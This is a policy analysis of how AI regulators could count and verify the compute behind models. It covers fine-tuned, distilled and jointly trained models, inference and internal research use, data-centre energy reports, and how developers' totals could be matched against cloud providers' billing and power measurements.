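An exempt modification can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount, so neither has a clear duty to notify. The first company would have had to notify if it had done the extra training itself, because the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it found out about the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes the continuing uncertainty about modified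 models to the Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

### Would another line work better?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend a lower figure for a related purpose. They wanted the United States to count fine-tuning towards its 10²⁶ threshold once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this level because they found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement in a language model's performance, of about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. For the model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, their threshold would be 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the Commission's.

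California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold. Fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30 per cent of the compute used to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but 3 per cent for a model trained with ten times as much. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because the organisation doing the fine-tuning needs only its own records, but it covers proportionally smaller changes as models grow.

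All of these compute thresholds would miss the fine-tuning that removed Llama 2 Chat's safety features for $200. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this kind of cheap but risky modification as a weakness of compute thresholds, along with the chance that a firm will stop training just below one. As one alternative, it considers asking whether the modifier altered the model's safety features. This is a better guide to risk in the Llama case, but a law based on it would regulate types of modification and would no longer need the compute figure.

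### The cumulative clauses in American law

SB 53, which California enacted, counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, this clause defines a frontier model. A separate clause defines a frontier developer and refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

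The two clauses may leave a gap when companies split the work. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on it.

A court could instead count the original run towards the second company's total, because the threshold in the first clause includes it. That reading would close the gap, but it might also cover a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The literal reading would not cover the start-up, which may be why the legislature worded the definition this way.

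The FRONTIER Act's threshold includes the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification", according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained or begun to train such a model, without requiring it to have supplied all the compute. The company that added 4 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be more likely to be covered than under SB 53. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set criteria for what counts as "substantial".

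Under both texts, the modifier has to know the cumulative total, or at least whether it exceeds 10²⁶, but doesn't have to report the figure.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the original developer is the better choice to report the compute. The customer uploads the data, but the developer runs the job, usually keeps the weights, and can calculate the number of operations from its own logs. The customer knows how many tokens it sent but may not know how many active parameters the model has, so it can only guess the number of operations, perhaps from the price.

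EU law may already support this approach. The Commission decides case by case whether the original developer or the customer has modified a model, and considers control of the weights an important factor. If it concludes that the developer made the modification, the one-third test doesn't apply, and the extra training counts as part of the developer's own model.

The developer would still have to count each customer's job separately. If 10,000 customers each added 10²⁰ operations to the 3 × 10²⁵-operation model, their jobs would add up to 10²⁴ operations, but each version of the model would include only one customer's share. A single total would therefore overstate the compute behind every version. It would be more sensible to report only unusually large jobs, each as a separate version.

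### Training on another model's outputs

With distillation, the company that trained the teacher model may not know that the student model exists. It can see that a customer bought a large number of outputs, but not what the customer did with them. The student's developer knows how many outputs it bought and how much training it did, but it usually can't find out how much compute was used to train the teacher.

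The European Commission's rule avoids this problem by leaving out the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues count the training of a developer's own teacher model, but are less clear about a teacher that belongs to another company. They would count what a developer incurs through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships", which suggests that it should include the compute used to generate the outputs it bought, but not all of the teacher's training.

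Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a correction that the student's developer could calculate without the teacher's figure. They estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about ten times the training compute, and recommend that regulators take this saving into account. At a factor of ten, the student in the table would count as 5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. But the factor is an upper limit, and they acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the saving. A flat multiplier would also overstate the total for a developer that took only a small part of its data from a teacher.

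### Training a model jointly

Partners can obtain all the figures if they agree to share them, but each might report only its own part. In the table's last case, each partner's compute is below 10²⁵, although the total for their model is above it. If both reported the full 1.2 × 10²⁵, a regulator might count the model twice.

The Commission looks for one responsible organisation. When a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the responsible organisation is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. If one company commissions a model from another and releases it under its own name, the first company is responsible. It may have none of the training logs, so its contract would need to give it access to them. Casper and colleagues treat organisations in a formal partnership as a single developer, which stops them from dividing a run to stay below a threshold.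 Companies that cooperate without a formal agreement could avoid this rule.

One joint report with a line for each partner's contribution would avoid gaps and double counting. Each partner could check its own line, including any work it had split across several compute providers.

### Open-source projects without a clear owner

Some projects have no coordinator to sign such a report. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, raised this objection to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule in its 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. The centre supported collecting data on the AI industry in principle, but pointed out that open-source contributors often work informally and in different countries, so it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" their model. It also feared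 that central reporting duties would discourage people from taking part.

The objection was aimed at questions about who holds a model's weights and how they protect them, and it is strongest there, because anyone who has downloaded a published model has its weights. Finding out who paid for the training is easier, because a run above the proposed rule's threshold would cost well over $100 million and somebody has to sign the contract for that many chips. Ownership is a more serious problem at lower thresholds, or if volunteers pool their own chips. Casper and colleagues recognise that detailed standards will have to address crowdsourced training.

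Under the proposed exemption for openly available resources, people building on open-source work would not have to count the compute used to produce it. One reason is practical, since records of where open models and data came from are often inconsistent. The other is that anyone can use these resources without effort, so they set a minimum level of capability available to everyone.

The exemption means that later developers don't have to trace the open-source project's contributors, but it doesn't identify who should report for the project itself. It also makes the later developers' totals less complete. The firm that added 5 × 10²⁴ operations to an open-weight model of 3 × 10²⁵ would report a seventh of the computation behind its product. A regulator might think the resulting model was much weaker than it is, and companies would have a reason to start from the strongest open model they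 could find.

The Commission's cumulative count, by contrast, includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might make special rules for an open model that has already passed a threshold, as SB 1047 would have done, but they don't say what the rules should be. A less burdensome remedy would be to keep the exemption and require the developer to name the open model it used. The regulator could then add that model's compute, if anybody had reported it.

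### What the original developer would have to disclose

To apply the European or American rules with confidence, modifiers need to know which version of the model the original compute total describes and which counting rule the developer used. For the Commission's fallback, they also need to know whether the model has systemic risk.

The EU's rules don't require developers to tell companies that build on their models the total compute used for the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies receive the model's architecture and parameters. But they can't estimate the original compute from the parameter count without knowing the number of training tokens.

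A modifier doesn't always need the exact compute total for the original model. If the original developer disclosed that its model took between 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier could add up to 8 × 10²⁴ and be sure it hadn't exceeded the Commission's one-third threshold. It could add up to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and be sure the cumulative total hadn't exceeded 10²⁶, the American threshold. Modifiers would need to ask for more detail only if the disclosed range left it unclear whether they had crossed a threshold.

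Alternatively, the modifier could report the compute it added and the name of the original model to a regulator that already had the original model's compute figure. This would keep that figure from competitors, but the modifier would need a simple rule for when to report, such as a fixed number of operations. The regulator might not have the figure, because the EU's documentation exemption for open-source models covers many of the models that anyone can download and modify.

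## Should compute for running models and for internal research be reported?

Regulators care about the total compute used to train a model mainly because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. That link has weakened because developers can now also improve a model with better algorithms, with more reinforcement learning, or by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The extra reasoning happens at inference, so the training total doesn't include it.

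Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, for example, that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before it. Epoch AI attributes the change to OpenAI's focus on new post-training techniques, which researchers had developed around September 2024. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, they could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

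GPT-5 may even have fallen below the American legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the weaker GPT-4.5 above it. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, those chips would have performed between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and could then grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Training totals would start to rise again, provided the counting rule includes post-training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't easily test the prediction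 unless the company reports the model's total training compute.

Longer reasoning at inference may be a more lasting problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or generates many answers. Pistillo and Villalobos had already listed heavy inference use as one of four ways to get a frontier model while staying below a training threshold. The other three involve building on smaller or existing models.

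### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues acknowledge that training compute doesn't track every risk and that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. They want regulators to treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and to have a way of updating it. The advantages of a compute threshold are that developers can estimate their total before training, regulators can verify it afterwards, and small companies and academics stay well below the threshold. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had already made a similar concession about post-training techniques in his paper with Koessler.

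This answers the GPT-5 example well. A filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as it catches the ones that need a closer look, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have caught both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The answer is weaker if dangerous models start to fall below the threshold, because regulators would then have to lower it, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't allow the Under Secretary to do that.

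The filter argument also leaves open what the regulator should look at next. Someone reviewing a model above the threshold might want to know at what scale it is running, for whom, and whether it is being used to help build its successor, none of which can be determined from its total training compute.

### What developers could already measure

Ansari examined the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that all three attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The survey leaves out the American state laws and South Korea's.

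Some laws cover the use of models, but the provisions described here don't require developers to report how much compute they use to run them. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its number of users, which is a rough proxy for inference. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call for summaries of the risks from internal use.

Ansari then lists 20 measures that a government could apply to inference. Six would monitor it, seven would verify the monitoring, and seven would restrict what a system does. The six monitoring measures are the closest to compute reporting:

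| Measure | What it would record | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens the model reads and generates for each request | Deployable now |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Tokens spent on reasoning, and work saved by reusing stored results | Deployable now |
| Location monitoring | The region that served the request | Deployable now |
| Account identity and tracing | Which account sent the request | Deployable now |
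| Workload classification | Which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active | Two to three years away |
| Power and cost monitoring | Energy and cost of each request | Speculative |

Counting tokens is the easiest because AI companies already do it for billing. Anthropic's service, for example, reports input, output and reasoning tokens separately for each request. The location records are less exact because they show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, but not which chips processed it.

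Of the 20 measures, Ansari rates 15 as deployable now. The rating means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, judging from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It doesn't mean that a regulator could trust the results. Ansari considers none of the measures adequate against a highly capable, state-level organisation running a model, and the ratings generally assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. With token counts, the company that does the counting is the one the regulator wants to know about. (A second person rated seven of the 20 measures and agreed exactly with Ansari on five.)

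A developer can convert tokens to operations by counting two operations per active parameter for each token, which is the formula for a forward pass. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 10 trillion tokens in a month, it performs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer would have to treat cached tokens separately, because the chips reuse stored results instead of calculating them again.

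### Inference for customers

The company that runs a model is the natural one to report the compute used to run it, and that company isn't always the developer. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported inference spending presumably excludes what Microsoft spends running them. A complete figure for one of these models would need reports from both companies, and a figure for an open-weight model would need reports from everyone who runs a copy.

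A regulator could use a monthly total of inference compute to see how widely people use a model and how much computing power its operator could redirect to another purpose. The total would reveal much less about what the model can do. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce a 1,000-token answer. An agent that uses the same model to generate 100 million tokens on one hard problem takes 2 × 10¹⁹, as much as 100,000 short answers. Critics of training thresholds worry about long reasoning like the agent's, but it adds the same amount to a monthly total as the short answers do. The largest amount of inference compute used on a single task would be more relevant to report, and it would be a much smaller number to track.

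A per-model total would also keep growing after training ends, for as long as people use the model, which may be years. If developers trained this model on 13 trillion tokens, its inference compute would exceed its pre-training compute after 39 trillion tokens, since training takes three times as many operations per token. A popular but harmless chatbot would eventually pass any fixed threshold, so an inference threshold would have to apply to a period, such as a month, or to a task.

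Operations may be the wrong unit as well. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Reports in FLOP would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity. Tokens are a closer measure of the work done, but a token from a small model isn't equivalent to one from a large model, so a developer would have to report tokens separately for each model.

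### Inference inside the company

Developers also run models for their own staff, and have begun to do so on a large scale. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Epoch AI calculated in October that this inference spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

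Only the developer can report how much compute goes to internal use. A compute provider sees chips in use on the developer's account, but probably can't tell whether an employee or a customer sent a request. The figures would show how much work a company gives its models, including unreleased ones. Under laws that require a report at deployment, a regulator might otherwise not know that the unreleased models exist.

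OpenAI published these numbers voluntarily. Dollars at customer prices are a poor unit for a regulator, though convenient for a company. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. Measured this way, a company whose staff switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and did the same work would appear to have cut its internal use by about 40 per cent.

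Internal inference is hard to assign to a model. If staff use model A to write the training code for model B, the operations take place in A but the benefit goes to B. Adding the operations to A's total would make A look more capable than it is, and adding them to B's would require the company to track which project each request was for. Under the European Commission's rules, some internal inference already counts towards B, namely the computation for private synthetic data and for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A separate report on internal inference would have to omit or mark those items so that a regulator who added the two reports together would not count them twice.

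### Research experiments

Experiments are just as hard to assign, and again only the developer knows what each job was for. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. A regulator who saw only the training totals, without experiments, might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

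The experiments may also affect how quickly other companies catch up. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of the exploration and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The cost of the final run is then a better guide to what imitators will have to spend than the total cost, which includes the experiments that led to the discovery. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't.

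If developers reported one company-wide total for research compute each quarter, they wouldn't have to divide experiments among models. A developer could calculate the total fairly easily by subtracting final training runs and compute used to serve customers from all its compute. But the remainder would also include internal use of finished models, unless the developer had labelled those jobs separately. The total would give competitors a good idea of the size of a company's research effort, though it wouldn't show what the research was about.

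### How leading developers divide their compute

The published figures come mostly from investor documents, and they measure spending:

| Developer and period | All compute | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion, including about $0.5 billion for final training runs |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion (44%) | At least $1.20 billion |
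| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion (27%) | At least $5.93 billion |

The OpenAI row is Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The documents list $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The Anthropic rows come from the company's stock-market filing, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* dates to 26 October 2026. The last column contains estimates by Tom's Hardware, which had to guess how much free access to Claude cost. If its upper estimate for free access is right, serving all users took about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

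The share of Anthropic's compute that served paying customers fell from 44 to 27 per cent in a year, even though its revenue grew fourteenfold. OpenAI's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's separate estimates. A regulator therefore couldn't apply one developer's split to another, or use last year's split for this year.

These figures also change so quickly that an annual report would be badly out of date before anyone read it. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, so the company must have spent more in the third quarter than in the whole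 first half.

None of these sources separates internal inference from research experiments. Investors have little need for that split, since both are costs of research. But a regulator would need it to find out how much of the research AI systems are doing themselves.

### Reporting on AI that builds AI

If AI systems take over much of the work of building new ones, progress could speed up before outsiders notice. This concern is behind the disclosure and audit requirements for "recursive self-improvement" that Representative Trahan was reportedly adding to the FRONTIER Act in November 2026. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the change doesn't specify what developers would have to disclose or whether that would include compute.

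Several companies already publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. A contribution can be one line or a thousand, though, and writing code is only part of research. OpenAI's ratio of agent hours to human hours covers more kinds of work, but an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person does.

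Researchers have also proposed ways to track automation by type of task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a proposed taxonomy of AI research and development that would help show which parts people still do. A compute measure would complement this because a company can take it from its logs instead of asking staff to judge how much an AI system contributed, although the company would still have to sort the computing jobs into categories.

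The most obvious compute measure of research automation, the share of a company's total used to run AI agents on research, could easily mislead. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 would use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run the AI systems doing its research, compared with 35 per cent for experiments and 20 per cent for synthetic data. The forecast could be far off, but the reasoning behind it is plausible, since a researcher who writes a short program can start an experiment that occupies thousands of chips. A regulator who saw a figure of 7 per cent might think that people were still doing most of the research when AI systems were doing nearly all of it.

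Counting the experiments that agents start would also help. Suppose a company uses 7 per cent of its compute to run research agents, 25 per cent on experiments those agents launch, and 10 per cent on experiments launched by people. The agents then control about 71 per cent of the compute used for experiments (25 of 35 percentage points). A company could record this automatically if each agent had its own account on the cluster. The record would be less meaningful if a person had to approve every job, because the log would show who approved the experiment and not who had the idea. An auditor could ask who had the idea for a sample of the jobs.

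### Environmental reports from data centres

Another group of proposals would make data centres report their electricity use and environmental effects, whoever is using the chips. In June 2026, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. It covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year on the "full range of environmental impacts", and the agency would publish the reports, apart from confidential commercial information. The agency could fine an operator whose report was more than six months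 late, though the bill sets no amount.

A 2024 Senate bill would have created only a voluntary reporting system, but H.R. 9183 would make reporting mandatory. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the day after the House bill. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances there, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They may also have to defend its 50-megawatt threshold, since a separate bill on electricity costs, which the House passed in September 2026, starts at 100 megawatts.

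A 50-megawatt site is large enough for frontier training. Assuming each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could power about 36,000 of them. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in 11 days and 10²⁶ in about three and a half months. An operator could stay below the 50-megawatt line with several unconnected sites of 40 megawatts each, and any of those could still train a model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations within two weeks.

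The proposed Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a Senate bill on energy permits released in September 2026, would also require reporting on data centres' electricity load. Its broader definition of a data centre covers uses including AI training and inference, ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency (The Legal 500, *BAAJA Blast Part 3*, 2026). This breadth makes sense for planning the electricity grid, which has to supply the same power whatever the chips are doing.

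For the same reason, energy figures alone can't separate training from inference. If one site trains a single large model and another answers customers' questions, and each draws an average of 50 megawatts for a year, both would report 438 gigawatt-hours. Even if training draws somewhat more power per chip, a site's total also depends on how many chips are busy, how efficient they are and how much cooling they need, so many different mixtures of work could produce the same total. An annual figure also hides hourly changes that might help tell them apart. Some work, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning, is both inference and training.

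To divide a data centre's electricity use by purpose, the operator would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and its tenants would have to identify what the jobs were for. Ansari found no vendor that reports energy use for individual requests. He classes such monitoring as speculative, though data centres already have power meters and chips can measure their own consumption. He expects the EU's energy-reporting rules for data centres to require it soon. Until then, an environmental agency can use a facility report to see how much electricity a site used, and a compute regulator can use it to estimate roughly the maximum computation that could have taken place there.

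## How could developers' and providers' records be matched?

A regulator could have a developer's total for training compute and a provider's record of chip-hours and still not know whether both refer to the same run. The two companies count different things, and the developer may have run hundreds of other jobs on the same account. Matching the records requires an agreed procedure, and researchers have published only parts of one.

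### From a planned run to a query

In the central step that Heim and colleagues describe, a developer required by law to report its compute would also give the information to its provider. The provider would compare it with the developer's actual use and flag any inconsistency for investigation. This could help an honest developer show, for instance, that it trained several small models and not one large one. Before giving the developer access to the chips, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

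The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that doesn't represent the UN's position, describes a similar check at the international level. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would verify the notice before providing large-scale compute. The requirement would at first apply only to large runs. The board considers the check technically feasible but doesn't assess the politics.

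Neither proposal explains how anyone would connect a notice from March with chip-hours from June. The obvious solution is a shared identifier, such as a reference number for each model. With that added, the whole procedure might look like this:

| Step | Published or inferred? |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer notifies the regulator of a planned run | Published |
| 2. The regulator issues a reference number | Inferred |
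| 3. The provider checks the notice before allotting chips | Published |
| 4. The provider logs the chip type, number of chips and hours under that number | Providers already log these for billing; the number is inferred |
| 5. The developer files its training total, utilisation and list of providers under the same number | Reporting of totals is published; the rest is inferred |
| 6. The provider files its log | Published as an option for large runs |
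| 7. Someone compares the two and queries differences | Published with the provider doing the comparison; inferred for a regulator or third party |

A model would have to keep the same number across providers, because a developer may pre-train it with one and later post-train it with another. The number would also prevent double counting when one provider rents chips from another. If Google placed a customer's run on chips it rents from SpaceX, both companies could report the same chip-hours, and the shared number would show the overlap.

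Early experiments would be harder to include because a developer often doesn't know yet which model those experiments will lead to. A practical scheme would probably require numbers only for large jobs and let the developer account for the rest as a single total.

### Who should compare the records?

The developer and provider could file separately with the regulator, the provider could certify the developer's report, or an independent body could hold both records.

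| Channel | Independence | Cost | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both file with the regulator | High, if neither sees the other's filing first | The regulator needs technical staff | The regulator sees both companies' figures |
| The provider certifies the developer's report | Low if the provider depends on the customer or owns part of it | Lowest for the government | The provider learns more about its customer; the regulator may see only problems |
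| An independent body holds both | High, depending on who chooses and pays it | Somebody has to set up and fund the body | The body sees everything; the regulator may see only its findings |

Certification is closest to what Heim and colleagues propose. They suggest that providers could contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would never see most customers' figures. But a provider earns money from the customer it is checking, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain from fast progress. The developer would also have to give its training total to a company that may be building a rival model.

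Separate filing avoids this problem but leaves the government to match the records. In the United States, the records would probably go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, find that the bureau already struggles to carry out its checks because it has a fairly small budget and outdated technology. They don't expect the $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap. Matching compute records would be a small task by comparison if only about 15 companies filed, as the bureau expected under its 2024 proposal. But the bureau would need staff who understand utilisation.

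Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors accredited by the bureau. Their proposal includes "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor checks how much capacity a cloud company has given each customer. No such accreditation system exists yet. The auditors' independence would also depend on who hires them, because an audit firm that relies on a developer for repeat business has some reason to accept a doubtful utilisation figure.

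For large runs on rented chips, separate filing seems the best of the three options, because the two records are a useful check only if they are independent. A provider that has seen the developer's total could confirm it without checking its own records.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sort the available information by how close it comes to the customer's work:

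| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Chip type, number of chips, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | In some ways, probably with a loss of performance |
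| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | In some ways, probably with a loss of performance |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are probably the most reliable because both sides have a reason to check them. If a provider logs too many hours, the customer will complain, and if it logs too few, it loses money.

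What a provider can measure on a server depends partly on the contract. On a "bare metal" server, the customer runs all the software and the provider controls only the network, so the provider may be unable to measure how busy the chips are. It would still know the chip type and the hours rented. It could also measure the data going in and out of the server, which can suggest whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job.

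Without the customer's code and data, a provider can't use the model-based formula for training compute. It also can't tell whether two jobs a month apart trained the same model unless the developer tells it.

### Can a provider tell training from inference?

A pure inference service shouldn't add to a training total, so a regulator would want to know what the chip-hours were used for. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with the hardware, because a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them is more likely than others to be training a large model. The provider could then ask the customer to declare the purpose, and could check the declaration with a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by their measured patterns. The provider would follow up if the classifier's result was uncertain.

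They cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, but doubt that this would carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even 95 per cent may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, including 20 training runs that the customer should report. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time for both kinds of job would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980. About seven in ten flags would be false alarms, so a flag should prompt a question rather than a penalty.

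Researchers have more recently tried to tell the two apart from electricity alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it hadn't encountered before. Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. The speed of this update depends on how fast the memory is, so the chip draws current in a different pattern.

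This is good evidence that training leaves a physical trace, but the conditions were much simpler than in a frontier data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and they say it is not yet known whether the method works on other hardware. Their training examples were forms of fine-tuning and did not include reinforcement learning, the case most likely to confuse a provider.

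*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole data centre, which would need far fewer sensors. It tests its detector on power traces generated by a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial at a real site.

Classifiers may be most useful for checking declarations. If a provider knows that a customer has declared a six-week training run, it only has to check whether the measurements are consistent with one, which is easier than identifying an unknown job.

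### Matching the records of one run

The pre-training run in the earlier example near the European threshold used 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the run achieves 40 per cent utilisation, each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run then takes about 5.4 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for 45 days.

The developer reports 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and the provider reports 5.4 million chip-hours. If the regulator converts the hours at peak speed, it gets 1.95 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the developer's figure and well above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Both reports are correct, but the regulator can match them only if somebody also reports the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieved (40% here).

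If the developer reports both the total and the utilisation, it can always make its records agree with the provider's, because any total up to 1.95 × 10²⁵ corresponds to some level of utilisation. For example, if the chips really ran at 55 per cent, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵, but the developer could report 7.8 × 10²⁴ at 40 per cent and the records would still agree. The check is much stronger if the provider measures utilisation, or if an auditor calculates it from the model's design and the logged speed of training.

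The regulator could also assume a high utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends a conservatively high estimate, so that a developer can't gain hidden computing capacity by running its chips more efficiently than the inspector expected. However, a high estimate can cause false alarms. At an assumed 60 per cent, the chip-hours in the example correspond to 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁴ unexplained even though the developer has hidden nothing.

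A measured figure can also mislead unless both sides define it in the same way. Suppose the chips repeat every forward pass, which adds a third to the operations. A provider counting everything the chips execute would measure about 53 per cent utilisation and calculate 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The developer would still be right to report 7.8 × 10²⁴ under the European Commission's rules, but its filing would need a separate line for the repeated operations.

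The hours may also differ, because providers bill for reserved chips whether or not the customer uses them. If the developer reserved the 5,000 chips for 60 days, the invoice would show 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer would have to account for the other 1.8 million as setup, failed jobs, experiments or idle time. A provider that measures power draw could confirm the idle time fairly easily, but it would need the developer to tell it which runs were experiments and which had failed.

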